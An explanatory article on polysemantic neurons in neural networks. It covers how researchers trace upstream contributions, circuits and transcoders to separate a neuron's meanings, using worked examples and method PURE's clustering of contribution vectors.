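# Separating polysemantic neurons by tracing their upstream inputs

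## What a neuron with several meanings is, and how its inputs are measured

An artificial neural network is made up of layers, each containing many small components called neurons, units or channels. A neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number, its activation. In a convolutional network, a kind common in image recognition, it outputs a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. A neuron's activation is often high when the input contains something a person can name, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a closing bracket. A polysemantic neuron has a high activation for several unrelated things, such as dogs and mazes, so a high activation alone is not enough to tell which of them was in the input.

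Neurons with several meanings make mechanistic interpretability harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much early work in the field looked at neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues report that researchers who inspected an image network in 2014 found edge detectors in the early layers and more complicated patterns deeper in. Others soon found neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. If every neuron were like that, one could read a network component by component. Neurons with several meanings prevent this, and the problem is worse when one feeds another. If each has five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings, too many to consider separately (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues,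 *Zoom In*, 2020).

### What counts as several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel. Olah and colleagues define it more formally as a rule that gives one number for each input and corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. Sometimes the direction lies along a single neuron. If that neuron responds to nothing else, it is monosemantic, which they call "pure".

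A neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things. InceptionV1, the image network the researchers studied most, has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way. The network builds this neuron from separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, but the researchers treat it as having one meaning because both pathways detect dog heads.

Their example of a truly polysemantic neuron is another InceptionV1 neuron, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it as much as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality that cats share with cars. Cammarata, a co-author, took this back in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which calls the canonical vision examples of polysemanticity errors. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, reports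 that he now thinks cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion work that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what one agrees to call a single concept. They still found some neurons that they consider genuinely polysemantic.

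A neuron's inputs provide firmer evidence for settling this argument. If cat faces and car fronts both excite the neuron through the same upstream (earlier-layer) detectors of slanted edges, then "V-shape" is a fair description and the neuron has one meaning. If whisker detectors excite it for cat faces and headlight detectors excite it for car fronts, there is a good case that it has two meanings, even if the outlines look alike to a person.

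### Superposition is one cause of it

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. It has been the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons since 2020. Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons respond the way they do, whereas polysemanticity is an observation about how they respond, though people sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

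*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how one number can store two features. Each feature, f₁ and f₂, is either 0 or 1, and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. When h is 1 the first feature is present, when it is −1 the second is, and when it is 0 neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in one input out of 10,000. Sharing therefore causes few errors as long as features are rare and seldom coincide, but the shared component responds to two different things.

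Shi and colleagues also give an example of polysemantic neurons without superposition, in which a layer has two features and two neurons. The first neuron outputs (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second outputs (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions don't line up with the neurons, but they are still at right angles, and adding or subtracting the two outputs recovers each feature exactly, up to a constant factor.

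A neuron can also end up with several meanings by chance. In small networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and that training can then leave them there. In language models, a neuron can also appear to have several meanings because it responds to a word's spelling. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), most of the neurons that fire for both senses of "bank" encode the form of the word rather than two compressed concepts.

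Cammarata proposes another cause, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or the negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He notes that these figures depend on the threshold for counting something as "one thing", and Nanda's objection also applies to that threshold. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues knew of no measurement of how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for a brain cell tuned to several variables at once.

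A neuron with several meanings usually seems to express only one of them on a given input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This evidence comes only from the neurons' outputs.

### The contribution vector

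Before it does anything else, a neuron adds things up. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the activations of the upstream neurons, w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights of their connections to the neuron under study, and b for a constant, the bias. The neuron's pre-activation is

z = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Many image networks then apply a function named ReLU, which keeps z if it is positive and otherwise gives 0.

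Because z is a plain sum, each term wᵢaᵢ is exactly what upstream neuron i added to it. The list of these terms for one input is the contribution vector, c = (w₁a₁, w₂a₂, …). It excludes the bias, which belongs to no upstream neuron. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) computes this vector for one image position at a time, both in convolutional layers and in the ordinary fully connected layers inside vision transformers.

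Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, show a real neuron whose strongest images are hairy dogs and mazes. A made-up miniature of it, with four upstream neurons and a bias of 0, is enough to see what the contributions add:

| Upstream neuron responds to | Weight | Dog: activation | Dog: contribution | Maze: activation | Maze: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
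| Snouts | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel walls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sharp contrast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 3.1 | | 3.1 |

Both images give the neuron an activation of 3.1, so the activation alone can't distinguish them. Their contribution vectors are very different, with (2, 1, 0, 0.1) for the dog and (0, 0, 2.5, 0.6) for the maze. The usual way to compare such vectors is cosine similarity, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only the contrast neuron contributes on both images, so the sum of products is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The lengths are about 2.24 and 2.57, so the similarity is about 0.01.

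Suppose a second dog photograph is fainter, and every upstream activation is half what it was for the first. The neuron's activation is only 1.55, but the contribution vector, (1, 0.5, 0, 0.05), points in the same direction as before, so its similarity to the first dog's vector is 1. Bağcı and colleagues want to know which upstream neurons took part, not how strongly, so they scale every contribution vector to length 1 before comparing them.

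Much of the activity in the previous layer doesn't affect the neuron in question, so comparing upstream activations without the weights can be misleading. Suppose both photographs were taken in bright sun, and a fifth upstream neuron, which responds to sunlight, has an activation of 3 in both but a weight of 0. Including it raises the similarity of the upstream activations from 0.08 to 0.71, which makes the dog and the maze look alike. The similarity of the contributions doesn't change, because the fifth neuron contributes 0 × 3 = 0 in both cases.

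### Gradients and relevance

The product wᵢaᵢ works when a single weighted sum connects the upstream neurons to the one under study. Two more general scores cover other cases, and both reduce to wᵢaᵢ in this one.

Gradient × activation multiplies each upstream activation by the slope of the neuron's own activation A with respect to it:

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂A/∂aᵢ

The slope is the change in A for a small change in aᵢ. For a ReLU neuron one linear map away, with z above 0, A = z. The slope with respect to aᵢ is then the weight wᵢ, so Rᵢ = wᵢaᵢ. In the miniature, the fur neuron has slope 2 and activation 1 on the dog image, so its score is 2, as in the table. If z is below 0, the slope and all the scores are 0, but this matters little when studying the inputs that excite a neuron most. With a smooth function f in place of ReLU, the slope becomes f′(z)wᵢ. Every score is multiplied by the same factor f′(z),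 and scaling the vector of scores to length 1 removes this factor if it is positive.

Further upstream, the gradient sums the effects along all paths to the neuron. There, the score describes the effect of small changes around one particular input, and its entries no longer have to add up to the activation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation goes about it differently. It starts with the neuron's activation and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each lower neuron put in:

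R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that lower neuron i added to zⱼ, the sum at upper neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j, which the rule divides among its inputs. If a lower neuron feeds into several upper ones, its relevance is the sum of its shares from each. At the first step Rⱼ is the neuron's own activation, which for an active ReLU neuron equals zⱼ, so the two cancel and the share is again wᵢaᵢ. On the dog image, the fur neuron contributed 2 of the 3.1, about 65%, so it receives that fraction of the relevance, which is again 2. Researchers have devised refined versions of the rule for different types of layer. Dreyer and colleagues default to gradient × activation, which they regard as a simple variant of relevance propagation for ReLU networks.

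In many current language models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate on the other. Tigges and colleagues study neurons of this kind. The exact split holds for each sum but not for their product, so anyone who wants one score per upstream neuron has to choose a rule for dividing the product.

### Tracing inputs and screening outputs

Researchers can separate a neuron's meanings by tracing its inputs, as PURE does when it clusters the contribution vectors of the images that activate the neuron most strongly. They can also use only the neuron's outputs, meaning which images or texts activate it and how strongly. Output-only methods often take little enough compute to screen a large number of neurons, scoring each one to decide which deserve a closer look. *NeuronScope* (2026) also works from outputs, but it aims more at describing neurons than at scoring them.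 Its language-model agents sort the texts that strongly activate a neuron into distinct meanings and write an explanation of each.

Nearly all of this work begins with top-activating examples, the images or texts in a large collection that make a neuron respond most strongly. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, take the top 100 images for each neuron. Such examples are easy to collect, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as among those for trained neurons.

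Clustering then sorts the examples into groups whose members are closer to each other than to the rest. The groups can differ depending on whether one clusters the examples' contribution vectors, activations or descriptions. To check whether a group's images show the same kind of thing, researchers often use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space so that those with similar meanings are close together. Short distances between the images in that space are a convenient substitute for human judgement, but they don't guarantee that a person would agree.

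The best-known alternative is to study the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the neurons. An SAE is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features out of a very large number. The reconstruction is approximate, so a model that runs on the reconstructed activity doesn't behave quite like the original.

Screening needs only a table of recorded activations, while tracing also needs the network's weights and the activity of the layer below for every example. Tracing can separate two images that produce the same activation in the neuron, such as 3.1, but not when both meanings reach the neuron through the same upstream neurons.

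## Tracing circuits through several layers, by hand and by program

The InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts is the standard example of a neuron with several meanings, though Cammarata now disputes its status. Olah and colleagues, who label it 4e:55, based their case on feature visualisation, which generates images that excite the neuron. Everything in such an image appears because it raised the neuron's activation, so the image is evidence about causes, whereas a set of photographs might share a property by coincidence. If 4e:55 responded only to something cats and cars have in common, there would have been no reason for eyes and whiskers to appear.

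This is decent evidence, but it doesn't rule out Cammarata's V-shape, because a whiskered face and the front of a car could both be clear examples of a V. Tracing the neuron's inputs might settle the question, but *Zoom In* doesn't do that. It does trace a car feature elsewhere in the same network, which ends up in neurons that mostly detect dogs.

### Cars among the dog detectors

Researchers trace a circuit by hand by reading the weights between neurons whose meanings they already know. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, such as 5×5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the upstream neuron excites the downstream neuron where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative.

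The car circuit starts with detectors for car windows and wheels. In a layer named mixed4c, one neuron combines them into a car detector, which responds to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. The car feature has its own neuron in this layer, but the weights to the next layer carry the car signal to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

Each of those dog neurons therefore has a second meaning with a known source. Its contribution vector should have large entries from dog-part detectors when the photograph shows a dog, and a large entry from the car detector in mixed4c when it shows a car.

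The network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal into others, which suggested to Olah and colleagues that the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate". Mixed neurons would have been hard to avoid if the network had detected cars and dogs by intertwined means from the start. This was their example of superposition, and it works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A layer of n neurons has room for a lot of superposition because, although only n directions can be at right angles to one another, exponentially many can be almost at right angles.

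The essay's best-tested reading of weights is of curve detectors, neurons in an earlier layer that respond to curves in a particular orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors. In the grid of weights from a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, and each marks a place where a short piece of the larger curve should be. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same places. The pattern of weights rotates with the curve detector's preferred orientation. The researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

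The researchers report no comparable test of the car circuit. The readings are also incomplete, because many of the grids combine two successive steps of the network and ignore a ReLU between them, and the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

The work was slow. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and by 2020 the team reported having spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They still thought they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Today's models are far larger, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect these models' features and circuits by hand.

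### Growing a circuit from one image

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) automates the tracing for image networks. The program takes a query image and finds several circuits in the network, each meant to represent one concept in the image. It computes two scores to decide whether to connect a neuron to one in the next layer.

The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures how much the downstream neuron depends on the upstream one. The program sets the upstream neuron to zero, runs the next layer again and records how far the downstream neuron's activation falls:

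drop = max(0, activation before − activation after)

The program then divides each drop by the sum of the drops. For a ReLU neuron one linear map away, the drop often equals the contribution. In the dog-and-maze example, setting the fur neuron to zero on the dog image lowers the activation from 3.1 to 1.1, a drop of 2, which is the fur neuron's entry in the contribution vector. The drop and the contribution can differ when some inputs are inhibitory. If a neuron receives 5 from one input and −3 from another, its activation is 2, and removing the first input lowers it only to 0, so the drop is 2 rather than 5. The program tests one neuron at a time because testing every combination would take exponentially long.

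The Semantic Flow Score measures whether the two neurons respond to the same images. The program collects the images that activate each neuron most strongly and computes

overlap = (images in both sets) / (images in the upstream neuron's set)

If each set has ten images and six are in both, the score is 0.6. Kwon and colleagues added this score because two neurons can depend strongly on each other without having anything recognisable in common.

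A circuit starts from a root, which is a neuron whose activation on the query ranks in the top 1% across all the images. The program scores every neuron in the next layer and keeps those that pass two thresholds, the first set by a statistical method for extreme values and the second equal to the average overlap. It repeats this from each new neuron until no more qualify, and does the same for every root. On a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in the network ResNet50, including one each for flags, a clock and the background sky.

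The circuits grow forwards, from a neuron to the neurons it drives, but separating a neuron's meanings requires tracing backwards to the neurons that drive it. The sensitivity score works in either direction, but the overlap score could make the program miss useful connections. For example, InceptionV1's car detector connects to one of the dog neurons. The car detector's top images are cars and the dog neuron's are probably nearly all dogs, so the overlap would be close to zero and the program would discard the connection, even though it explains the dog neuron's second meaning.

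Another oddity in the published ResNet50 circuits is that channel 861 appears in several successive blocks of one circuit, and channel 1617 does the same in another. ResNets have skip connections that add each block's input to its output, so a link between channels with the same number in successive blocks is partly automatic and is weak evidence of how a concept develops.

To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues zeroed all the neurons in them for 100 random ImageNet images and recorded the average logit, a network's raw score for a class. They compared this with zeroing the same number of neurons chosen from outside the circuits or at random.

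| Network | Unaltered | Circuits zeroed | Outside the circuits zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

Zeroing the circuits caused an average drop of 8.6 points, compared with 2.35 for random neurons. For neurons outside the circuits, the average drop was 1.6 points by the figures in the table, though the paper gives it as 1.74. The program therefore finds neurons that the network relies on for these images. However, an earlier gradient-based method by Rajaram and colleagues ranks connections slightly better. It gave slightly steeper curves when Kwon and colleagues removed connections from ResNet50's last block in order of importance. But that method finds one circuit for a whole set of images, so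 it can't separate the flags from the clock.

The logits don't show whether each circuit represents a single concept. The evidence on that comes from a study in which 33 people rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. More than 90% found the connections appropriate. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be split between several circuits.

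The circuits helped to explain one mistake, in which ResNet50 classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. When the researchers zeroed circuits, removing one for soccer-ball patterns raised the score for the correct class the most. When they amplified circuits, the largest increase came from one for black objects and schipperkes.

### Dividing up the input to a language-model neuron

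The neurons in a language model don't receive their inputs directly from the neurons one layer down. A transformer, the usual architecture, keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), known as the residual stream. Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, contains the neurons. Both read from the stream and add their output back into it. At any depth, therefore, the stream is a sum, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) sets out:

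x = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

where each c is the output of one earlier component, or the token's initial embedding. A neuron with input weights w computes w·x, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of w and x, and this divides exactly into w·c₁ + w·c₂ + w·c₃ and so on.

One complication is that the model rescales the stream before the MLP reads it. A common version divides x by a number r, roughly the typical size of its entries. Since r depends on all the components at once, the division is no longer exact in general. The usual remedy is to freeze r at the value it has on the text in question and treat it as a constant:

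z = w·c₁/r + w·c₂/r + w·c₃/r + …

Suppose r is 2 and the three products are 6, 3 and −1. The components then contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5, and z is 4. Because r is the same for every component, freezing it doesn't change their relative shares. But the shares only describe how the model arrived at 4 on this text. They don't predict what z would be without the first component, because removing it would also change r.

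One can divide further. The output of an MLP is itself a sum over its neurons, each of which adds its activation a times a vector of output weights d. An upstream neuron therefore contributes

a · (w·d) / r

to the neuron under study. This is the language-model counterpart of wᵢaᵢ, with w·d/r playing the part of the connecting weight, even though the two neurons may be twenty layers apart.

For an attention head, one also freezes the attention pattern, the numbers that determine how much the head copies from each earlier token. The head's output is then a weighted sum that one can trace back to those tokens.

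In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated each one most, and divided the activation among the preceding tokens. The nearest eight tokens accounted for it well only in the first three layers, so the few words around the place where a deeper neuron fires may not be enough to tell its meanings apart.

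### Replacing the neurons before tracing

For several years most researchers didn't trace language-model circuits in neurons, because they expected neurons with several meanings to make the circuits too hard to follow. SAE features looked cleaner, but each one is typically a combination of many neurons, so following a feature through an MLP to a later feature means dealing with all those neurons and their nonlinear functions. One can compute a gradient instead, but it only holds for the text it was computed on.

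Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round this by replacing the whole MLP. A transcoder is a much wider network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input:

features: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
output: W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. An SAE is instead trained to reproduce its own input. If feature i has activity fᵢ and writes the vector dᵢ to the stream, and a later feature j reads with the vector eⱼ, then i contributes fᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ) to j. Only fᵢ depends on the text, while dᵢ·eⱼ is a fixed connection that one can inspect without running the model. To find a circuit, one takes the strongest contributors to a feature, then the strongest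 contributors to those, and so on back to the tokens.

The formula is the same as for ordinary neurons, apart from the scale r, so the advantage of transcoders is better units. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on a mid-sized model by examining 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. From the weights alone, they also found that the tokens most directly connected to one GPT-2 feature were "owsky", "zyk", "kowski" and similar name endings, which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

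At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up in *Circuit Tracing*. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they froze the attention patterns and the scale, as above, and drew an attribution graph, in which each connection shows how much one active feature added to another.

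One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path runs through features for writing that word's initial in the right place, and the paths meet in features that promote "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D matters here, so the researchers grouped them by hand. When they suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial weakened too, as expected from the graph.

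These circuits are traced in an imperfect substitute for the model. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When transcoder features replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half the test prompts, though this was a fairly hard test because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. They put whatever the features miss on a particular prompt into error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one stops there. On one garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't work out what had triggered the refusal.

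The transcoder could match the model's outputs perfectly and still compute them by different steps. On an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The collapsed version is much easier to read, but it is wrong if the model really does build up the signal step by step. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeated the method on GPT-2 and confirmed that it finds interesting structure, but also hinted at such differences between the transcoder's steps and the model's.

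Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features and measuring the results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the substitute and the model responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to write "Sally" again, but omits the step in which a head matched the two occurrences of "Aunt".

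Learned features can also have multiple meanings. In a graph about Michael Jordan and basketball, the researchers included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They kept it because one of its meanings was relevant to the prompt, which is roughly what one would have to do with a polysemantic neuron.

### Tracing the neurons themselves

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, and transcoders performed clearly better. But they set neurons below a certain activation to zero, which discards part of the computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that nobody had run the obvious comparison, replacing the learned features with neurons and keeping the rest of the method the same.

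The researchers compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored every neuron for its effect on that preference, kept the top ones as the circuit and set the others to their average activation. Faithfulness is the fraction of the original preference that remains. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. For their size, SAE circuits did about as well. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

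Two changes made neurons look better than they had in earlier comparisons. The first was to use the activations of the neurons themselves instead of the MLP's output vector, whose entries are mixtures of neurons. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to replace the usual method, integrated gradients, with a form of relevance propagation named RelP. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in the paper's set-up.

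RelP also supplies a rule for dividing up the product in a gated neuron. Suppose one component adds 2 to the first sum and 1 to the second, and another component adds 0 and 2. The sums are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. Gradient × activation gives the first component 2×3 + 1×2 = 8 and the second 0×3 + 2×2 = 4. That makes 12, twice what the neuron produced, so RelP halves the scores to 4 and 2. (The gate also passes through a smooth function, whose effect RelP freezes as a constant multiplier. The example leaves it out.)

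Connections turned out to be less sparse than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. This is less encouraging than the figure of 200 neurons, because telling a neuron's meanings apart requires its incoming connections.

For a comparison with attribution graphs, they repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that the Anthropic researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with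 the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

These results don't show that each neuron has only one meaning. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A neuron in one of the agreement circuits has positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative ones on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. A circuit can include such neurons because it describes only what they do on the text being studied. When a neuron responds to two kinds of text, its incoming connections will differ between them as long as different inputs drive it on each.

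Someone still has to interpret the 257 neurons for one question, and Arora and colleagues built ADAG to automate this step. For each neuron, it records how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then describe each group. The researchers scored each description by how well another model could predict the recorded numbers from it. On the capitals task, automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, and human ones scored 0.78. For descriptions of a group's effects on the output, the scores were 0.81 for automatic and 0.65 for human.

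ADAG groups different neurons that do the same job. Separating the meanings of one neuron would instead require sorting that neuron's responses into groups with different inputs, as PURE does for images by looking only one layer back. The token contributions that ADAG records could also be used for this, though Arora and colleagues don't do so.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes the choice between neurons and transcoders look less stark. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its reading and writing vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of one neuron. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations and most of the transcoders' faithfulness. The copies also reappeared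 when a transcoder was retrained, whereas the other features varied more between training runs and had changed less from their random starting values. This suggests that much of what transcoders get right in late layers was already present in the neurons. The conclusion does not cover the earlier layers or the late-layer activity that no single neuron accounts for.

Support for neuron circuits also comes from a more recent model than the Llama and Gemma models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse computation in the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

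Researchers can also train models whose neurons are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same performance. They also hold across inputs, and many are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. But this method requires training a model from scratch, and in their forum post about the work, the researchers consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way, because of the expense.

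## PURE: sorting a neuron's images by the inputs that drove it

PURE separates a neuron's meanings by tracing its inputs back one layer, since tracing the whole circuit may not be necessary. Dreyer and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin presented the method at a computer-vision workshop in 2024. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit and that a neuron is polysemantic because several circuits pass through it. If so, dog images and maze images should activate the neuron through different upstream neurons, and one can sort the images by which upstream neurons were involved.

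### From 100 images to two virtual neurons

PURE starts with the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly, as measured by the highest value in the neuron's grid of activations. For each image, the researchers run the network forwards, then compute gradients backwards from the neuron, stopping at the layer below. Multiplying these gradients by that layer's activations gives the image's contribution vector.

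PURE then groups the 100 vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, which is two in most of the paper. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, reassigns the vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Take the made-up dog-and-maze neuron from the first section, and give it two images of each kind:

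| Contribution vector | Fur | Snouts | Parallel walls | Sharp contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dog 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Maze 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Maze 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Centre of the dog cluster | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Centre of the maze cluster | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Each centre represents a virtual neuron. When a new image activates the original neuron, PURE computes the image's contribution vector and finds the nearest centre, without changing the network. A vector of (1.5, 0.9, 0, 0.3) is about 0.5 from the dog centre and 3.1 from the maze centre, so the response counts as a dog response.

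PURE assigns each image to only one group, so a photograph of a dog in a maze would count as either a dog or a maze. This may seldom matter, because Shone and Dunlap found that language-model neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, though nobody has shown the same for these image networks.

Faint images could be a bigger problem, because k-means uses straight-line distance, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. Suppose one meaning reaches the neuron through a single upstream neuron that contributes 4, and another through 16 upstream neurons that contribute 0.25 each. Both add up to 4, but the first meaning's cluster centre is 4 from zero and the second's is only 1. A faint image of the first kind, contributing 0.4, is then closer to the wrong centre (about 1.1 away) than to its own (3.6 away). Scaling the vectors to length 1, as Bağcı and colleagues do in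 DUNE, prevents this. Dreyer and colleagues describe no such step, but they tested only each neuron's strongest images, where scaling matters less.

PURE requires modest computation. Once researchers have found the top images, a layer of 2,048 neurons needs 204,800 partial backward passes, each through only one layer. Dreyer and colleagues call this slightly more demanding than clustering activations, which needs no backward pass.

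### How many neurons had several meanings

The experiments cover the penultimate layer of three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The researchers used CLIP to judge whether a group of images belonged together.

They first cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation traced the neuron's peak activation back to the pixels, and the crop kept the region that scored above 1% of the maximum. CLIP then turned each crop into a vector. For any grouping of a neuron's crops, two averages summarise the result:

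within = average CLIP distance between crops in the same group
between = average CLIP distance between crops in different groups

A good grouping has a small average distance within groups and a large one between them. Suppose two dog crops are 3 apart, two maze crops are 3 apart, and each dog crop is 7 from each maze crop. Grouping by subject gives averages of 3 within and 7 between, so the between-group average is larger by 4. Putting one dog and one maze in each group gives 7 within and 5 between, so the between-group average is smaller by 2.

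Before testing PURE, Dreyer and colleagues used this difference to look for polysemantic neurons. For every neuron, they clustered the CLIP vectors into two groups without looking at the neuron's inputs. Most ResNet-50 neurons improved somewhat. This is expected because k-means groups similar images, so it usually finds slightly tighter groups even among pictures of one thing. A few hundred of the 2,048 neurons improved much more, and these looked clearly polysemantic.

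That is around 10–20% of the layer, but the count is rough and has no stated cutoff. The researchers also picked five neurons at random and judged three of them polysemantic. Five is a very small sample, but three out of five would be surprising if only 10–20% of neurons were polysemantic, so the few hundred may be just the most obvious cases.

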